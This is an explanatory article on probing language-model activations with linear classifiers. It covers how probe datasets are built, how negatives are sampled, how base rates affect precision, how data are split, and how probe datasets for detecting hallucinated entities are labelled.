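# Probing language models for linear representations of token-level features: dataset construction and controls

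## Tokens, activations and linear probes

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network's internal state carries. A researcher runs text through a trained language model, records the vectors it computes, and trains a small classifier to predict some property of the text from those vectors alone. If the classifier does well on text outside its training data, the property is *decodable* from the vectors. Over the past decade, researchers have probed for grammar, sentiment, geography and programming languages. The finest-grained probes predict a property of one unit of text at one position, such as whether it contains a digit, is a verb, or appears in a line of Python.

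### From text to vectors

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens before the model runs. Common words usually stay whole, and rarer ones are split into pieces. For example, the tokenizer of the language model BERT splits "hitchhiking" into "hitch", "hi" and "king" (*The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, 2024), where "king" is unrelated in meaning to the original word. Anyone who labels tokens has to account for such pieces, because a token vocabulary doesn't match a dictionary of words. A *word type* is a string considered apart from where it occurs, whether it is a full word or a fragment, and each occurrence is an *instance* of that type.

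The model then swaps each token for a vector from a lookup table, the token's *embedding*. The table has one row per vocabulary entry, so every instance of "love" starts from the same row, whatever the sentence. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and every layer adds its output to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the *residual stream*. For one token, after layer $\ell$, it is

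$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding, $a_k$ is the output of the $k$-th attention block and $m_k$ the output of the $k$-th MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that processes each position by itself. Attention is the part that moves information from one position to another. An *activation* is the vector for one token at one layer. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

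The token embedding remains part of that sum at every layer. Information determined by the token string alone is therefore present from the start, and Elhage and colleagues observe that information in the stream persists unless a later layer deletes it. How easily it can be extracted still varies by layer. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), a linear classifier trained to identify the token performed very well in the earliest layers and worst around the middle of the network, then partly recovered in later layers before declining again near the end.

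Information from the surrounding text reaches a token's vector through attention, which takes a few layers. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied this process using words that can be tokenized either whole or in pieces. At the input to the first layer, the vector for the last piece is only that piece's embedding. In Llama 2-7B, a model with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, attention in the second layer brings in a signal from the earlier piece, and the MLP combines the two into something closer to the vector for the whole word. Across twelve models, this assembly was concentrated in the first 6–30% of the layers. It can fail, depending on where the word is split. When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", the model's next-token predictions nearly matched those for the intact word, but when it was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted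 continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as though "d" had begun a new word. A researcher with word-level labels must therefore choose which piece to probe. The last piece is the natural choice, but its vector may not represent the whole word.

Most current language models are *decoders*, which learn to predict the next token and pass information only forwards through the text. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) describes the mask that enforces this direction. Before attention converts its scores into weights, the mask adds $-\infty$ to every score that would let a token draw on a later one, so the corresponding weights are zero.

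A decoder's causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting a token's activation, which limits what a probe can recover. "Love" is a noun in "Love is blind" and a verb in "Love your neighbour", but nothing comes before it in either sentence, so a decoder computes the same activation for it in both, at every layer. No probe on that activation, however powerful, can get both right. *Improving Transfer Learning for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (2025) reports that many token-labelling tasks have labels that depend on later tokens. Kukić and colleagues get round the mask by feeding in the same text more than once, so that tokens in the later copies come after the whole sentence. Encoder models such as BERT have no such mask, so their activations draw on the tokens on both sides.

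### The probe and its scores

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, described the method for image-recognition networks and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the model. The comparison holds only if measuring changes nothing, so the researcher freezes the model's weights and trains the probe alone. For a yes-or-no feature a linear probe has the form

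$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ holds one weight for each of its entries, and $b$ is a single offset. On Llama 2-7B that makes 4,097 trainable numbers. Training adjusts them to give the correct labels in a training set as high a probability as possible (it minimises the average negative logarithm of that probability). The problem is convex, which means that the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The score that counts comes from a *held-out set*, tokens that played no part in the training. A probe with thousands of weights can fit a small training set even when the labels are random, and its training score is then worthless.

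Suppose that activations had only two entries, and that training for the feature "contains a digit" had ended at $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$. Four held-out tokens, with invented activations, might come out like this:

| Token | Contains a digit | Activation $h$ | $w \cdot h + b$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | yes | (2.0, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| 7 | yes | (1.5, 1.0) | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| seven | no | (1.2, 0.9) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
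| cat | no | (0.5, 1.0) | −1.0 | 0.27 |

With the usual threshold of 0.5, the probe predicts yes for the first three tokens and misclassifies "seven". Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the plane, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it. The line $2h_1 - h_2 = 1$ separates the yes predictions from the no predictions. For activations with 4,096 entries, the line becomes a flat surface of 4,095 dimensions, but the probe works the same way.

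Five scores recur in the literature:

- Accuracy is the share of all tokens that the probe labels correctly, here 3 out of 4.
- Precision is the share of the probe's yes answers that are right, here 2 out of 3.
- Recall is the share of the true positives that the probe finds, here 2 out of 2.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$ for precision $P$ and recall $R$, here 0.8.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly drawn positive token scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one. Here it is 1.0, and guessing gives 0.5.

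In the example, AUROC is perfect but accuracy is not, because the tokens are ranked correctly and only the threshold is off. A threshold of 0.7 would classify "seven" correctly. Accuracy is more misleading when positives are scarce. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) probed seven language models for more than 100 features. Positives make up 20% of their part-of-speech data, so always predicting "no" would give about 80% accuracy but zero recall. They use F1 as their main measure.

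None of these scores measures the amount of information in an activation. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the same picture. The dump contains at least as much information, but a person couldn't read it quickly enough to escape the lion. In an image network, no layer can hold more information about the picture than the layer before it. Yet when Alain and Bengio trained linear probes to predict the object's class from the layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. The later layers had put the information into a form that a linear probe could use more easily. In a transformer, a single token's activation can also gain information with depth, because attention can bring in facts about neighbouring tokens that the token's own embedding never contained.

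### Features that need context and features that do not

In probing, a *feature* is a property of a token that people can label. It is *context-free* if the token string alone determines the label, $y = g(\text{token})$, and *context-dependent* if the same token can have different labels in different contexts, $y = g(\text{token}, \text{context})$.

The feature "contains a digit" is context-free, so a table with one entry per vocabulary item would get every label right. Gurnee and colleagues labeled this feature and ten similar ones, such as "all capitals" and "has a leading space", by running pattern-matching rules over the raw token strings. Part of speech is context-dependent. For example, "love" is a verb in "they love music" and a noun in "their love of music". The feature "is Python code" is also context-dependent, because a comma, a bracket or the word "return" can appear in a Python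 file, in a file in another language or in a letter, and these cases can only be distinguished by the surrounding text.

These cases lie on a scale. What varies is how uncertain the label remains once the word is known, and information theory has a measure for that, the conditional entropy:

$$H(Y \mid T) = -\sum_t p(t) \sum_y p(y \mid t) \log_2 p(y \mid t),$$

where $T$ is the token, $Y$ the label, and the probabilities are frequencies in some body of text. For "contains a digit" the result is 0 bits. If "love" is a noun half the time and a verb half the time, the inner sum for that word is a full bit; if it is a verb nine times in ten, about 0.47. "Is Python code" lies towards the far end, since most tokens leave the matter nearly as open as it was, though a token such as "def" narrows it considerably.

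Part of speech depends less on context than many people assume. Cohen's lecture slides, *Part-of-Speech Tagging*, report that 13.2% of English word types have more than one possible tag. Because many of these words are very common, they make up 56.2% of running text. Even so, most of them must have one dominant use, because a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag and calls unknown words nouns is 90% accurate, according to slides by Christopher Manning. Good taggers reach about 97%. A probe that scores 91% on part of speech may therefore have learned very little beyond the identity of the word.

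How much context a feature requires also depends on the dataset. If every "love" in a dataset is a verb, the word alone determines its part-of-speech label, even though labeling "love" in English generally requires context.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual reason for expecting a linear classifier to work is the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a network represents features as directions in the space of its activations. In the version of Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, an activation is approximately a sum

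$$h \approx x_1 d_1 + x_2 d_2 + \dots$$

in which each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $d_i$ and a strength $x_i$ that varies with the input. Only this last step is linear. The strengths themselves may be very complicated functions of the text. Elhage and colleagues argue that the arrangement suits the machinery: a typical layer begins with a linear operation, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if the feature has its own direction, and cannot if the coding is more tangled.

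Directions need not be exactly perpendicular, so there can be many more features than dimensions, with some interference between them. For this reason, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) splits the hypothesis into two claims, that features are represented linearly and that they can be accessed linearly. A linear probe tests the second claim. The paper proves that even when the first claim holds, linear and non-linear decoding differ in what they can achieve.

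Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak form, that some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong form. For instance, several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because finding a nonlinear feature doesn't rule out linear ones. Lee and colleagues propose asking instead whether a given feature is linearly represented in a particular model, layer and dataset. The feature counts as linearly represented if some linear map from the activations predicts its labels with an average error below a stated tolerance.

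Results from a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello show why the feature's definition matters. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The researchers used the same board positions and the same kind of probe in both cases and changed only the labels.

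Lee and colleagues also distinguish between how a representation forms and whether the model uses it. A probe can show that a feature has become decodable, but not that the model's later computation depends on it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that an activation may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

A high score can come partly from the probe or the dataset, so even the claim that the model formed the feature is harder to establish than the score suggests. Training the model may also have contributed less than it seems. Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of an untrained network already cut the probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%, which is why later studies use untrained networks as a baseline. The probe can assemble a feature that the model never formed. Gurnee and colleagues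 imagine a model with one direction for "red" and another for "triangle". A linear probe that adds the two and sets a high threshold will detect red triangles, although the model has no separate representation of them. A probe can also memorise which words go with which label. Control tasks measure its capacity to do this by assigning labels to words at random. Finally, if every "love" in the dataset is a verb, a probe can label them all correctly from the embedding, and it would score the same if the model had never processed the rest of the sentence.

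## Choosing positive and negative tokens

A linear probe learns whatever separates the positive tokens in its training set from the negative ones. If the positives are past-tense verbs and the negatives are mostly nouns and punctuation, a probe labeled "past tense" can score well by detecting verbs of any tense.

Building a dataset takes five steps:

1. Choose a body of text and tokenize it.
2. Label the text, using pattern-matching rules, human annotators, a database of facts or another model.
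3. Transfer the labels to tokens, since most labels belong to words, phrases or whole documents.
4. Sample positive and negative tokens. A corpus may hold millions of tokens, of which only a few have the feature.
5. Divide the sample into a training set and a held-out set.

The 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues is a good worked example because they published a sampling rule for each kind of feature they probed. Their summary table covers 157 yes-or-no features in ten categories, from "all capitals" to "belongs to the Republican Party".

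### Where the labels come from

Most of the text came from the test portion of The Pile, a large public collection on which the probed models had trained. Regular expressions (pattern-matching rules) were enough to label features of the token string. Features of LaTeX, the typesetting language of many scientific papers, also required a small parser and a decision about which tokens to count as part of the feature. Gurnee and colleagues counted every token inside a subscript's braces as part of the subscript, but not the opening "_{".

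Some labels came with the documents. Europarl, a collection of parliamentary proceedings, records the language of each text, and The Pile records whether a text came from Wikipedia, patents or emails. For programming languages, the researchers ran a code-recognition program on source files and kept only those it classified with more than 90% confidence. This filter removes mislabelled files but probably also hard cases, so a probe's score applies to files that look typical of their language. File-level labels are also wrong for some tokens. A Python file may open with a licence in plain English, so the researchers skipped the first 50 tokens of each file. This helped little with HTML and XML, where plain text appears throughout.

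The researchers looked up people's names and their gender, occupation or political party in Wikidata, a public database, then searched The Pile for those names. When several people shared a name, they chose the one with the most Wikidata entries, assuming that a text more often refers to the better-known person.

Human annotators supplied the grammatical labels, but the study is inconsistent about their source. The appendix text names the Penn Treebank, while the summary table lists "EWT", the English Web Treebank. The table is almost certainly right. It gives 281,044 tokens, whereas the Penn Treebank has one million words from the Wall Street Journal alone, according to its publisher, the Linguistic Data Consortium. Universal Dependencies, a project that annotates many languages with one set of grammatical labels, lists 254,820 words for *UD English EWT*, and splitting some of them into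 pieces would plausibly yield 10% more tokens. The feature names also fit, since "PROPN", "nmod:poss" and "VerbForm_Ger" belong to the Universal Dependencies scheme.

The correction changes the text used for the probes. *English Web Treebank* (Bies, Mott and colleagues, 2012) describes a corpus of weblogs, newsgroups, emails, reviews and Yahoo! Answers posts, which are very different from edited newspaper prose. According to Universal Dependencies, annotators labeled the grammatical relations by hand in the project's own scheme, but a program converted the part-of-speech labels from an older scheme, with some manual corrections.

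Researchers can mix these methods in one dataset. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) compared an internal signal across four kinds of generated token. It identified answers by exact matching, names with an entity tagger, numbers with a regular expression, and function words with part-of-speech rules. Its analysis used at most 500 tokens of each kind so that the most common kind could not dominate.

### Matching word labels to tokens

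Annotators label words, but the tokenizer splits some words into pieces. Researchers usually match labels to pieces by character position. Counting from zero, "hitchhiking" in "They went hitchhiking" runs from position 10 up to position 21. BERT's three pieces, "hitch", "hi" and "king", run from 10 to 15, 15 to 17 and 17 to 21, so all three lie inside the verb. The researcher can then keep one piece per word or label every piece a verb. Labeling every piece puts "king" among the verbs and gives long words extra weight.

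When a tokenizer splits a word into pieces, a probe's accuracy can depend heavily on which piece it is given. In *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021) tested nine languages on the multilingual encoders mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa. The mBERT tokenizer split only 14.3% of English words, but 67.3% of Finnish words and 75.7% of Korean ones. A small non-linear probe trained to pick the grammatical case of a Finnish noun from 12 options reached 33.0% accuracy on the first piece and 90.7% on the last. Finnish marks case with endings, which usually fall in the last piece, so a researcher who probed only first pieces might have concluded that mBERT barely represents Finnish case.

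The gap between first and last pieces was smaller in higher layers, and for recognising names the choice hardly mattered. Averaging the pieces can also do worse than using the last one. In *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (2024), probes for word forms in the model mT5 scored 82.57% on the last piece and 75.28% on the average. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) therefore used the last piece. Another reason to use the last piece in a decoder is that the causal mask keeps information from later pieces out of earlier pieces' activations.

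### A sampling rule for each kind of feature

Gurnee and colleagues chose negatives differently for different kinds of feature. The table gives the main rules, along with the average share of positives.

| Feature | Positives | Negatives | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token string, e.g. "contains a digit" | Random tokens that match the pattern | Random tokens that do not | 26% |
| LaTeX, e.g. "is in a numerator" | Random tokens with the feature | Half from the natural complement, if there is one, and half random | 26% |
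| Part of speech, e.g. "is a noun" | Tokens with that label | Any other tokens | 20% |
| Word form, e.g. "is past tense" | Tokens with that form | Tokens of the same class, e.g. other verbs | 20% |
| Language of a text | Texts in that language | Texts in the eight other languages | 11% |
| Occupation | Surnames of people with that occupation | Surnames of people with the five others | 17% |

They built another dataset, of compound words such as "social security", from specially matched phrases.

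Denominators are the natural complement to numerators. Suppose a model had a direction for "inside a fraction" but none for numerators in particular. A dataset of 26 numerator tokens and 74 random negatives might include only one denominator. A fraction detector would then flag all 26 numerators and produce one false positive, for a precision of 0.96, and would pass for a numerator detector. If half the negatives were denominators, the same detector would produce at least 37 false positives and its precision would fall to about 0.41.

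The restriction for verb tense works in the same way. All the negatives are verbs, so knowing that "walked" is a verb doesn't help the probe decide whether it is in the past tense. The researchers did not restrict the negatives for part of speech, so a noun probe has to distinguish nouns from verbs and adjectives, but also from commas, which are much easier to tell apart from nouns. Its score averages over these easy and hard distinctions, in proportions that depend on how common each type of token is.

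Facts about people need different precautions, because a probe can learn who is famous instead of what politicians have in common. Gurnee and colleagues dropped names that occurred only once and allowed each remaining name at most three appearances per dataset. They cut each text to 128 tokens ending with the name, and probed only the surname, since first names reveal gender. These steps reduce the shortcuts but don't remove them, because attention can carry information about the first name into the surname's activation, and the preceding text may already have called the person "the senator".

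### What the negatives rule out

Gurnee and colleagues use the feature "is a politician" to show two ways the choice of negatives can go wrong. If the dataset contains only names of politicians and other people, a probe can succeed by learning a direction for anything political, which would also respond to "The Democratic Party". If the negatives are random tokens, the probe can succeed by learning a direction for people in general, because very few random tokens belong to the names of non-politicians.

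The occupation data partly solves this problem. The negatives for "politician" are the surnames of actors, athletes, journalists, researchers and singers, so a general person detector couldn't tell the two classes apart. A detector for political content still could, and ruling it out would require further negatives, such as the names of parties, parliaments and laws.

Each added group of negatives rules out one alternative explanation, but the researcher has to think of that explanation first. Precision and recall can help. According to Gurnee and colleagues, high recall with low precision may mean that the model represents something broader than the label, and high precision with low recall may mean that it represents something narrower. The first pattern can appear only if the dataset contains enough negatives from the broader category to produce false positives.

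Their own search for individual neurons that detect the titles of scientific papers shows what happens otherwise. They used non-title tokens as negatives, and one neuron (a single entry in the inner vector of an MLP) had an F1 above 0.95. But paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations across the text, and the rest were section titles.

Both results can be true of the same neuron. Suppose that a paper's first 1,024 tokens include 12 from its title and 15 from section headings, and that the neuron fires on all 27 and nothing else. Then only 44% of its activations are on the title. Suppose also that a probing dataset drawn from many such papers has 260 title tokens and 740 random other tokens. About 11 of the others will be from headings, so precision is 260/271, or 0.96, and F1 is 0.98. The headings barely affect these scores because the researcher oversampled title tokens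 and left headings at their natural frequency.

### Base rates

The share of positives in a dataset, its *base rate*, affects precision in the same way for every feature. If a probe has recall $r$ and a false-positive rate $f$ (the share of negatives it wrongly accepts), and a share $\pi$ of the tokens are positive, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Consider a probe with a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.02. Among 100,000 tokens it would perform as follows at two base rates:

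| Base rate | Positives | True positives found | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20,000 | 19,000 | 1,600 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 95 | 1,998 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Both rows describe the same probe. It looks excellent when 20% of tokens have the feature, as in the part-of-speech data, but when only one token in a thousand has it, about 19 out of 20 of the probe's detections are wrong. To reach a precision of even 0.5 at that lower rate, the probe would need a false-positive rate below one in a thousand.

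F1 depends on the share of positives in the dataset, so an F1 score from a sampled dataset is hard to interpret without that share, and scores for features with different shares are not directly comparable. Recall, the false-positive rate and AUROC do not depend on the share. A reader who knows the recall and false-positive rate can therefore calculate the precision on other text from its share of positives. This assumes that the negatives in that text resemble those in the dataset; if they include many more section headings, for example, the false-positive rate changes.

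Base rates also affect training. When positives are rare, a probe can reach a low average loss by answering "no" almost everywhere. A common remedy is to weight each class $c$ by

$$w_c = \frac{N}{K N_c},$$

where $N$ is the number of training tokens, $K$ the number of classes and $N_c$ the number of tokens in the class. Every class then has the same total weight. Gurnee and colleagues trained all their probes with balanced weights, so at 20% positives an error on a positive token costs four times as much as an error on a negative one.

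The weights can become extreme. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) sorted the tokens of fiction into time, space, causality, character and others. A "causality" token had a weight of 41.89 and an "others" token 0.28. By the formula, a weight of 41.89 means that causality made up about 0.5% of the tokens. As the study notes, weighting cannot make up for a lack of examples. Weighting multiplies the influence of each of the few examples available, including atypical and mislabelled ones.

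Balanced weights also change the meaning of the probe's output, which becomes roughly the probability that a token would be positive if both classes were equally common. Under that assumption, an output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If only 0.1% of tokens are positive, the odds shrink by a factor of 999, and the probability is about 0.9%.

Another way to balance a dataset is to discard negatives until the classes are equal, which wastes data when positives are scarce. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compared the two approaches on whole texts, including a dataset of spam emails. With 1–10 positive examples, keeping a large number of negatives raised the AUROC of the best probes on that dataset by 0.045 on average, compared with a balanced set. With 50–150 positives, the gain was zero. When the spam probes were tested on text messages instead of emails,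 training on many negatives slightly lowered recall, by 0.031 with few positives and 0.059 with more. Probes trained on the extra negatives apparently learned something specific to ordinary emails.

### Averaging over a span

Some features belong to a whole passage. Every token of a French speech is in French, but a model might represent this only at certain tokens, and the researcher cannot know in advance which ones. For language, programming language and source of text, Gurnee and colleagues therefore trained the probe on the mean activation over all the tokens of a sequence. This reduced their 14.4 million tokens of parliamentary text to 28,084 training and test examples.

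Averaging a neuron's activations over a text hides which tokens it responds to. If a neuron has activation 1 on French nouns and 0 on everything else, and a fifth of French tokens are nouns, its average is 0.2 over a French text and 0 over an English one. Any threshold between those values classifies every text correctly, but the neuron would miss four out of five French tokens. Because the averages can't show whether a neuron detects French tokens in general or only French nouns, the researchers went back and recorded the neurons' activations token by token before describing them as French neurons.

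The same caution applies to a probe trained at a single position. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) estimated directions for the truth of an answer and the sentiment of a review from each text's last token, then used them to score every relevant token. In every case, the highest score in the text gave a lower AUROC than the last token's score. The directions did not transfer to other positions, although directions estimated from all positions might have done better. A probe used to make claims about individual tokens therefore needs to be tested on individual tokens, even if its training labels describe whole texts.

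### Dividing the data

Assigning tokens at random to the training and held-out sets fails for many features. Tokens from one Python file share variable names, subject matter and the same earlier text, all of which leave traces in their activations. If some of them are in the training set and others in the held-out set, a probe can score well on the held-out set by learning to recognise the file. Splitting by document avoids this by keeping all the tokens of a file in the same set. For a feature that is constant within a file, the number of files is also a better guide to the sample size than the number of tokens. The programming-language data of Gurnee and colleagues has 2.8 million tokens but only 5,397 files.

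Splitting by document still leaves the same words in both the training and test sets. This matters most for context-free features. Every instance of "42" has the same embedding, so at the embedding layer a held-out "42" is an exact copy of a training example, and classifying it correctly is no evidence that the probe detects digits in general. Splitting by word type puts all instances of a word in the same set. A probe for "contains a digit" then has to classify numbers absent from its training set, and a part-of-speech probe can't succeed by memorizing that "music" is a noun.

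Splitting the data by word type doesn't remove all the information in the word itself. An unseen verb ending in "-ed" may have an embedding close to those of other such verbs, so a probe can label it correctly without using the rest of the sentence. The split tests whether the probe generalises to new words, but testing whether the model used the context requires words that take different labels in different sentences.

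Using both splits at once wastes much of the data. If a researcher reserves 20% of the documents and, independently, words that account for 20% of the tokens, the training set retains 64% of the data and the held-out set 4%. The remaining 32% combines training words with held-out documents or the reverse, and must be discarded. Holding out words is also a problem for small word classes. The English Web Treebank contains only 22 determiners, such as "the" and "every", counting all forms of a word as one, so a held-out fifth would be four or five words, and the score would depend heavily on which ones were chosen.

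Names of people raise the same issue. A cap of three appearances limits how much a probe can gain from memorising one politician, but a random split can still put the same politician in both the training and test sets. Splitting by person would prevent that overlap.

In *Test Harder than You Train*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021) made the held-out examples harder than the training examples. They argue that this helps show whether a probe decodes linguistic knowledge, since a shortcut that works on easy examples may fail on hard ones.

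### Labels from a model with web search

No regular expression or treebank can label a token as part of a false statement, so recent datasets have used language models to do the labeling. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) aimed to detect *hallucinations*, false details that a model presents as fact, while the model was still writing. It restricted the task to entities, such as names, dates and citations, because an entity has a definite start and end. A claim may be spread over a sentence, and earlier methods rewrote the text to isolate claims, which broke the link to the original tokens.

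The probed models generated the text. The researchers took LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 factual questions, and wrote about ten times as many new ones on famous people, court cases, scientific topics and citations. Each prompt asked for as many specific details as possible, to give the model many chances to make errors. Claude 4 Sonnet, a language model with web search, then marked the entities in each answer, looked for evidence and labelled each entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinated and gave every token the label of its entity.

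The researchers checked the labels in two ways. A human annotator, working independently with web search, agreed with the model's labels on 84% of 50 entities. The researchers also inserted 904 known errors into Wikipedia passages. The pipeline caught 80.6% of these errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

The base-rate formula applies to labellers as well as probes. If those two rates held for ordinary answers in which one entity in five was false, about 83% of the labels would be right, which is close to the agreement with the human annotator. But only 56% of the entities labelled hallucinated would be false. These errors limit how well a probe can learn, and they also affect the test, because the same pipeline labelled the held-out data. A probe that correctly accepted a true entity would be marked wrong if the labeller had flagged it.

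Training had to deal with two further problems. Most tokens are outside any entity, so Obeso and colleagues gave tokens inside entities ten times the weight of the rest. And within a false entity, most tokens may be innocent. In "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong. The loss therefore combines a term for single tokens with a term for whole entities:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_{s} \mathrm{BCE}\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big).$$

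BCE (binary cross-entropy) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The probe's output for token $i$ is $p_i$, the token's label is $y_i$, its weight is $w_i$, and the label of entity $s$ is $y_s$. The second sum uses only the highest-scoring token of each entity, so the probe needs to give a high score to just one token in a false entity but must give low scores to all tokens in a true one. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first and then increasingly from the highest-scoring token in each entity.

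For evaluation, the researchers again took the highest score in each entity. They compared linear probes with three measures of the model's uncertainty: perplexity (how improbable the generated token was under the model), entropy (how spread out the model's probabilities were over possible next tokens) and semantic entropy (how much the meaning varies across repeated answers). The table shows AUROC for two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on long answers from LongFact and short trivia answers.

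| Method | Long, 8B | Long, 70B | Short, 8B | Short, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Entropy | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The linear probes had a clear lead on long answers, but on short answers simple entropy beat the smaller model's probe. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities, the larger model's probe detected 65% of the hallucinated entities in long answers. Adding small trainable adapters to the model raised this to 72%, but adapters change the model's computation, so that result doesn't describe the original activations.

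This test uses supported entities as negatives, so a probe gains nothing by just detecting names and dates. This makes the test harder and more informative than one that uses random tokens. However, the scores don't count false alarms on ordinary words, which a user watching a model write would notice. In the comparison with uncertainty measures, a probe could also gain from recognising citations if models invent citations more often than city names. A classifier given only the text of each entity would show how large that gain is.

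Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower in AUROC on long answers than probes trained on long ones, however many short examples they had. On short answers, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below those trained on short ones. Labeled answers from one model could also be used to train a probe on another. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on text from Llama-3.1-8B as on text Mistral had generated itself. An expensive dataset can therefore be reused, and *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) used the published annotations to train linear and non-linear probes on a Qwen model.

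In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) produced a much larger set from the same prompts. They sampled four answers per prompt from Gemma-3-12B-IT and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract and check about 5 million entities. Gemini labelled 65.5% supported, 22.9% unsupported and 11.6% as having insufficient information. It checked each entity twice, and the researchers moved any entity with differing verdicts to the insufficient-information group. Repetition removes random errors, but not mistakes that the model makes both times. Counting the insufficient-information group as hallucinated, as Obeso and colleagues do with uncertain entities, would raise the share of positives from 22.9% to 34.5%.

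Prasad and colleagues put all the answers to a prompt in either the training set or the validation set, so no prompt appeared in both. They also divided the task between two nonlinear probes. The first finds entities by predicting whether each token belongs to the same entity as the token before it, and the second predicts whether an entity is false. The second probe is trained only on entities, so ordinary words serve as negatives only for the first. They found that separating the two tasks was critical for reliable detection.

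## Probes on ordinary text: features fixed by the token and features that need context

A researcher can train the same kind of probe at every layer and plot its held-out score against depth. For a context-free feature, the token's embedding already determines the label, so the curve shows how accessible that information stays as later layers add to the vector. For a context-dependent feature, the curve should start at the score that the token alone allows and rise as attention brings in the surrounding text. Results on natural text follow this pattern only roughly. Some properties of the token string are hard to decode from the token's own activation, and some labels that seem to need context are largely predictable from the token.

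### Word identity and word form across the layers

The simplest context-free feature is the identity of the token. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* probed for it on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained to represent the meaning of whole texts. The probe at each layer multiplies the activation by a square matrix and adds an offset, $z = W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$. It then picks the token whose row in the model's embedding table has the highest cosine similarity with $z$. This task is trivial at the embedding layer, because $z$ is the token's own row when $W$ is the identity matrix and $b$ is zero. Accuracy would therefore start high for almost any model, trained or not, and only its change over later layers is informative.

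Accuracy dipped in the middle of the network and again near the end. The final dip plausibly occurs because a decoder's last activations have to express a prediction of the next token. The middle dip is harder to explain. The middle layers also did worse than their neighbours on many tests of meaning, such as classifying and retrieving texts, so they don't seem to be simply replacing information about wording with information about meaning. They also tend to compress the vectors of a text into fewer directions, but a similar dip appeared in a model with little such compression, so compression can't be the whole explanation.

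*Model Internal Sleuthing* used one probe to predict a word's *lexeme*, the dictionary word it is a form of, and another to predict its *inflection*, such as plural or past tense. "Walk" and "walked" share a lexeme, while "walked" and "jumped" share an inflection. The study covered 25 models, from BERT Base to Llama 3.1 8B, and sentences in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. The word alone usually determines both labels, with exceptions such as "saw", which can be a form of "see" or a tool, and "put", which can be present or past.

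In English, the accuracy of linear probes for the lexeme started at 0.8–1.0 and fell with depth, most steeply in encoders such as BERT. The fall was largest in Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25, while accuracy in Russian and Chinese stayed at 0.6–0.8 in later layers. Accuracy for inflection hardly changed, staying near 0.9–1.0 at every depth in English and around 0.8–0.9 in Turkish.

The gap between the lexeme and inflection curves may reflect the difficulty of the two tasks as much as any tendency of models to discard the word and keep the grammar. According to the study, there are far more lexemes than inflections, and rare words account for most of the errors. A layer that slightly blurred the differences between all words would cause errors in choosing among thousands of lexemes long before it affected a choice among a few inflections.

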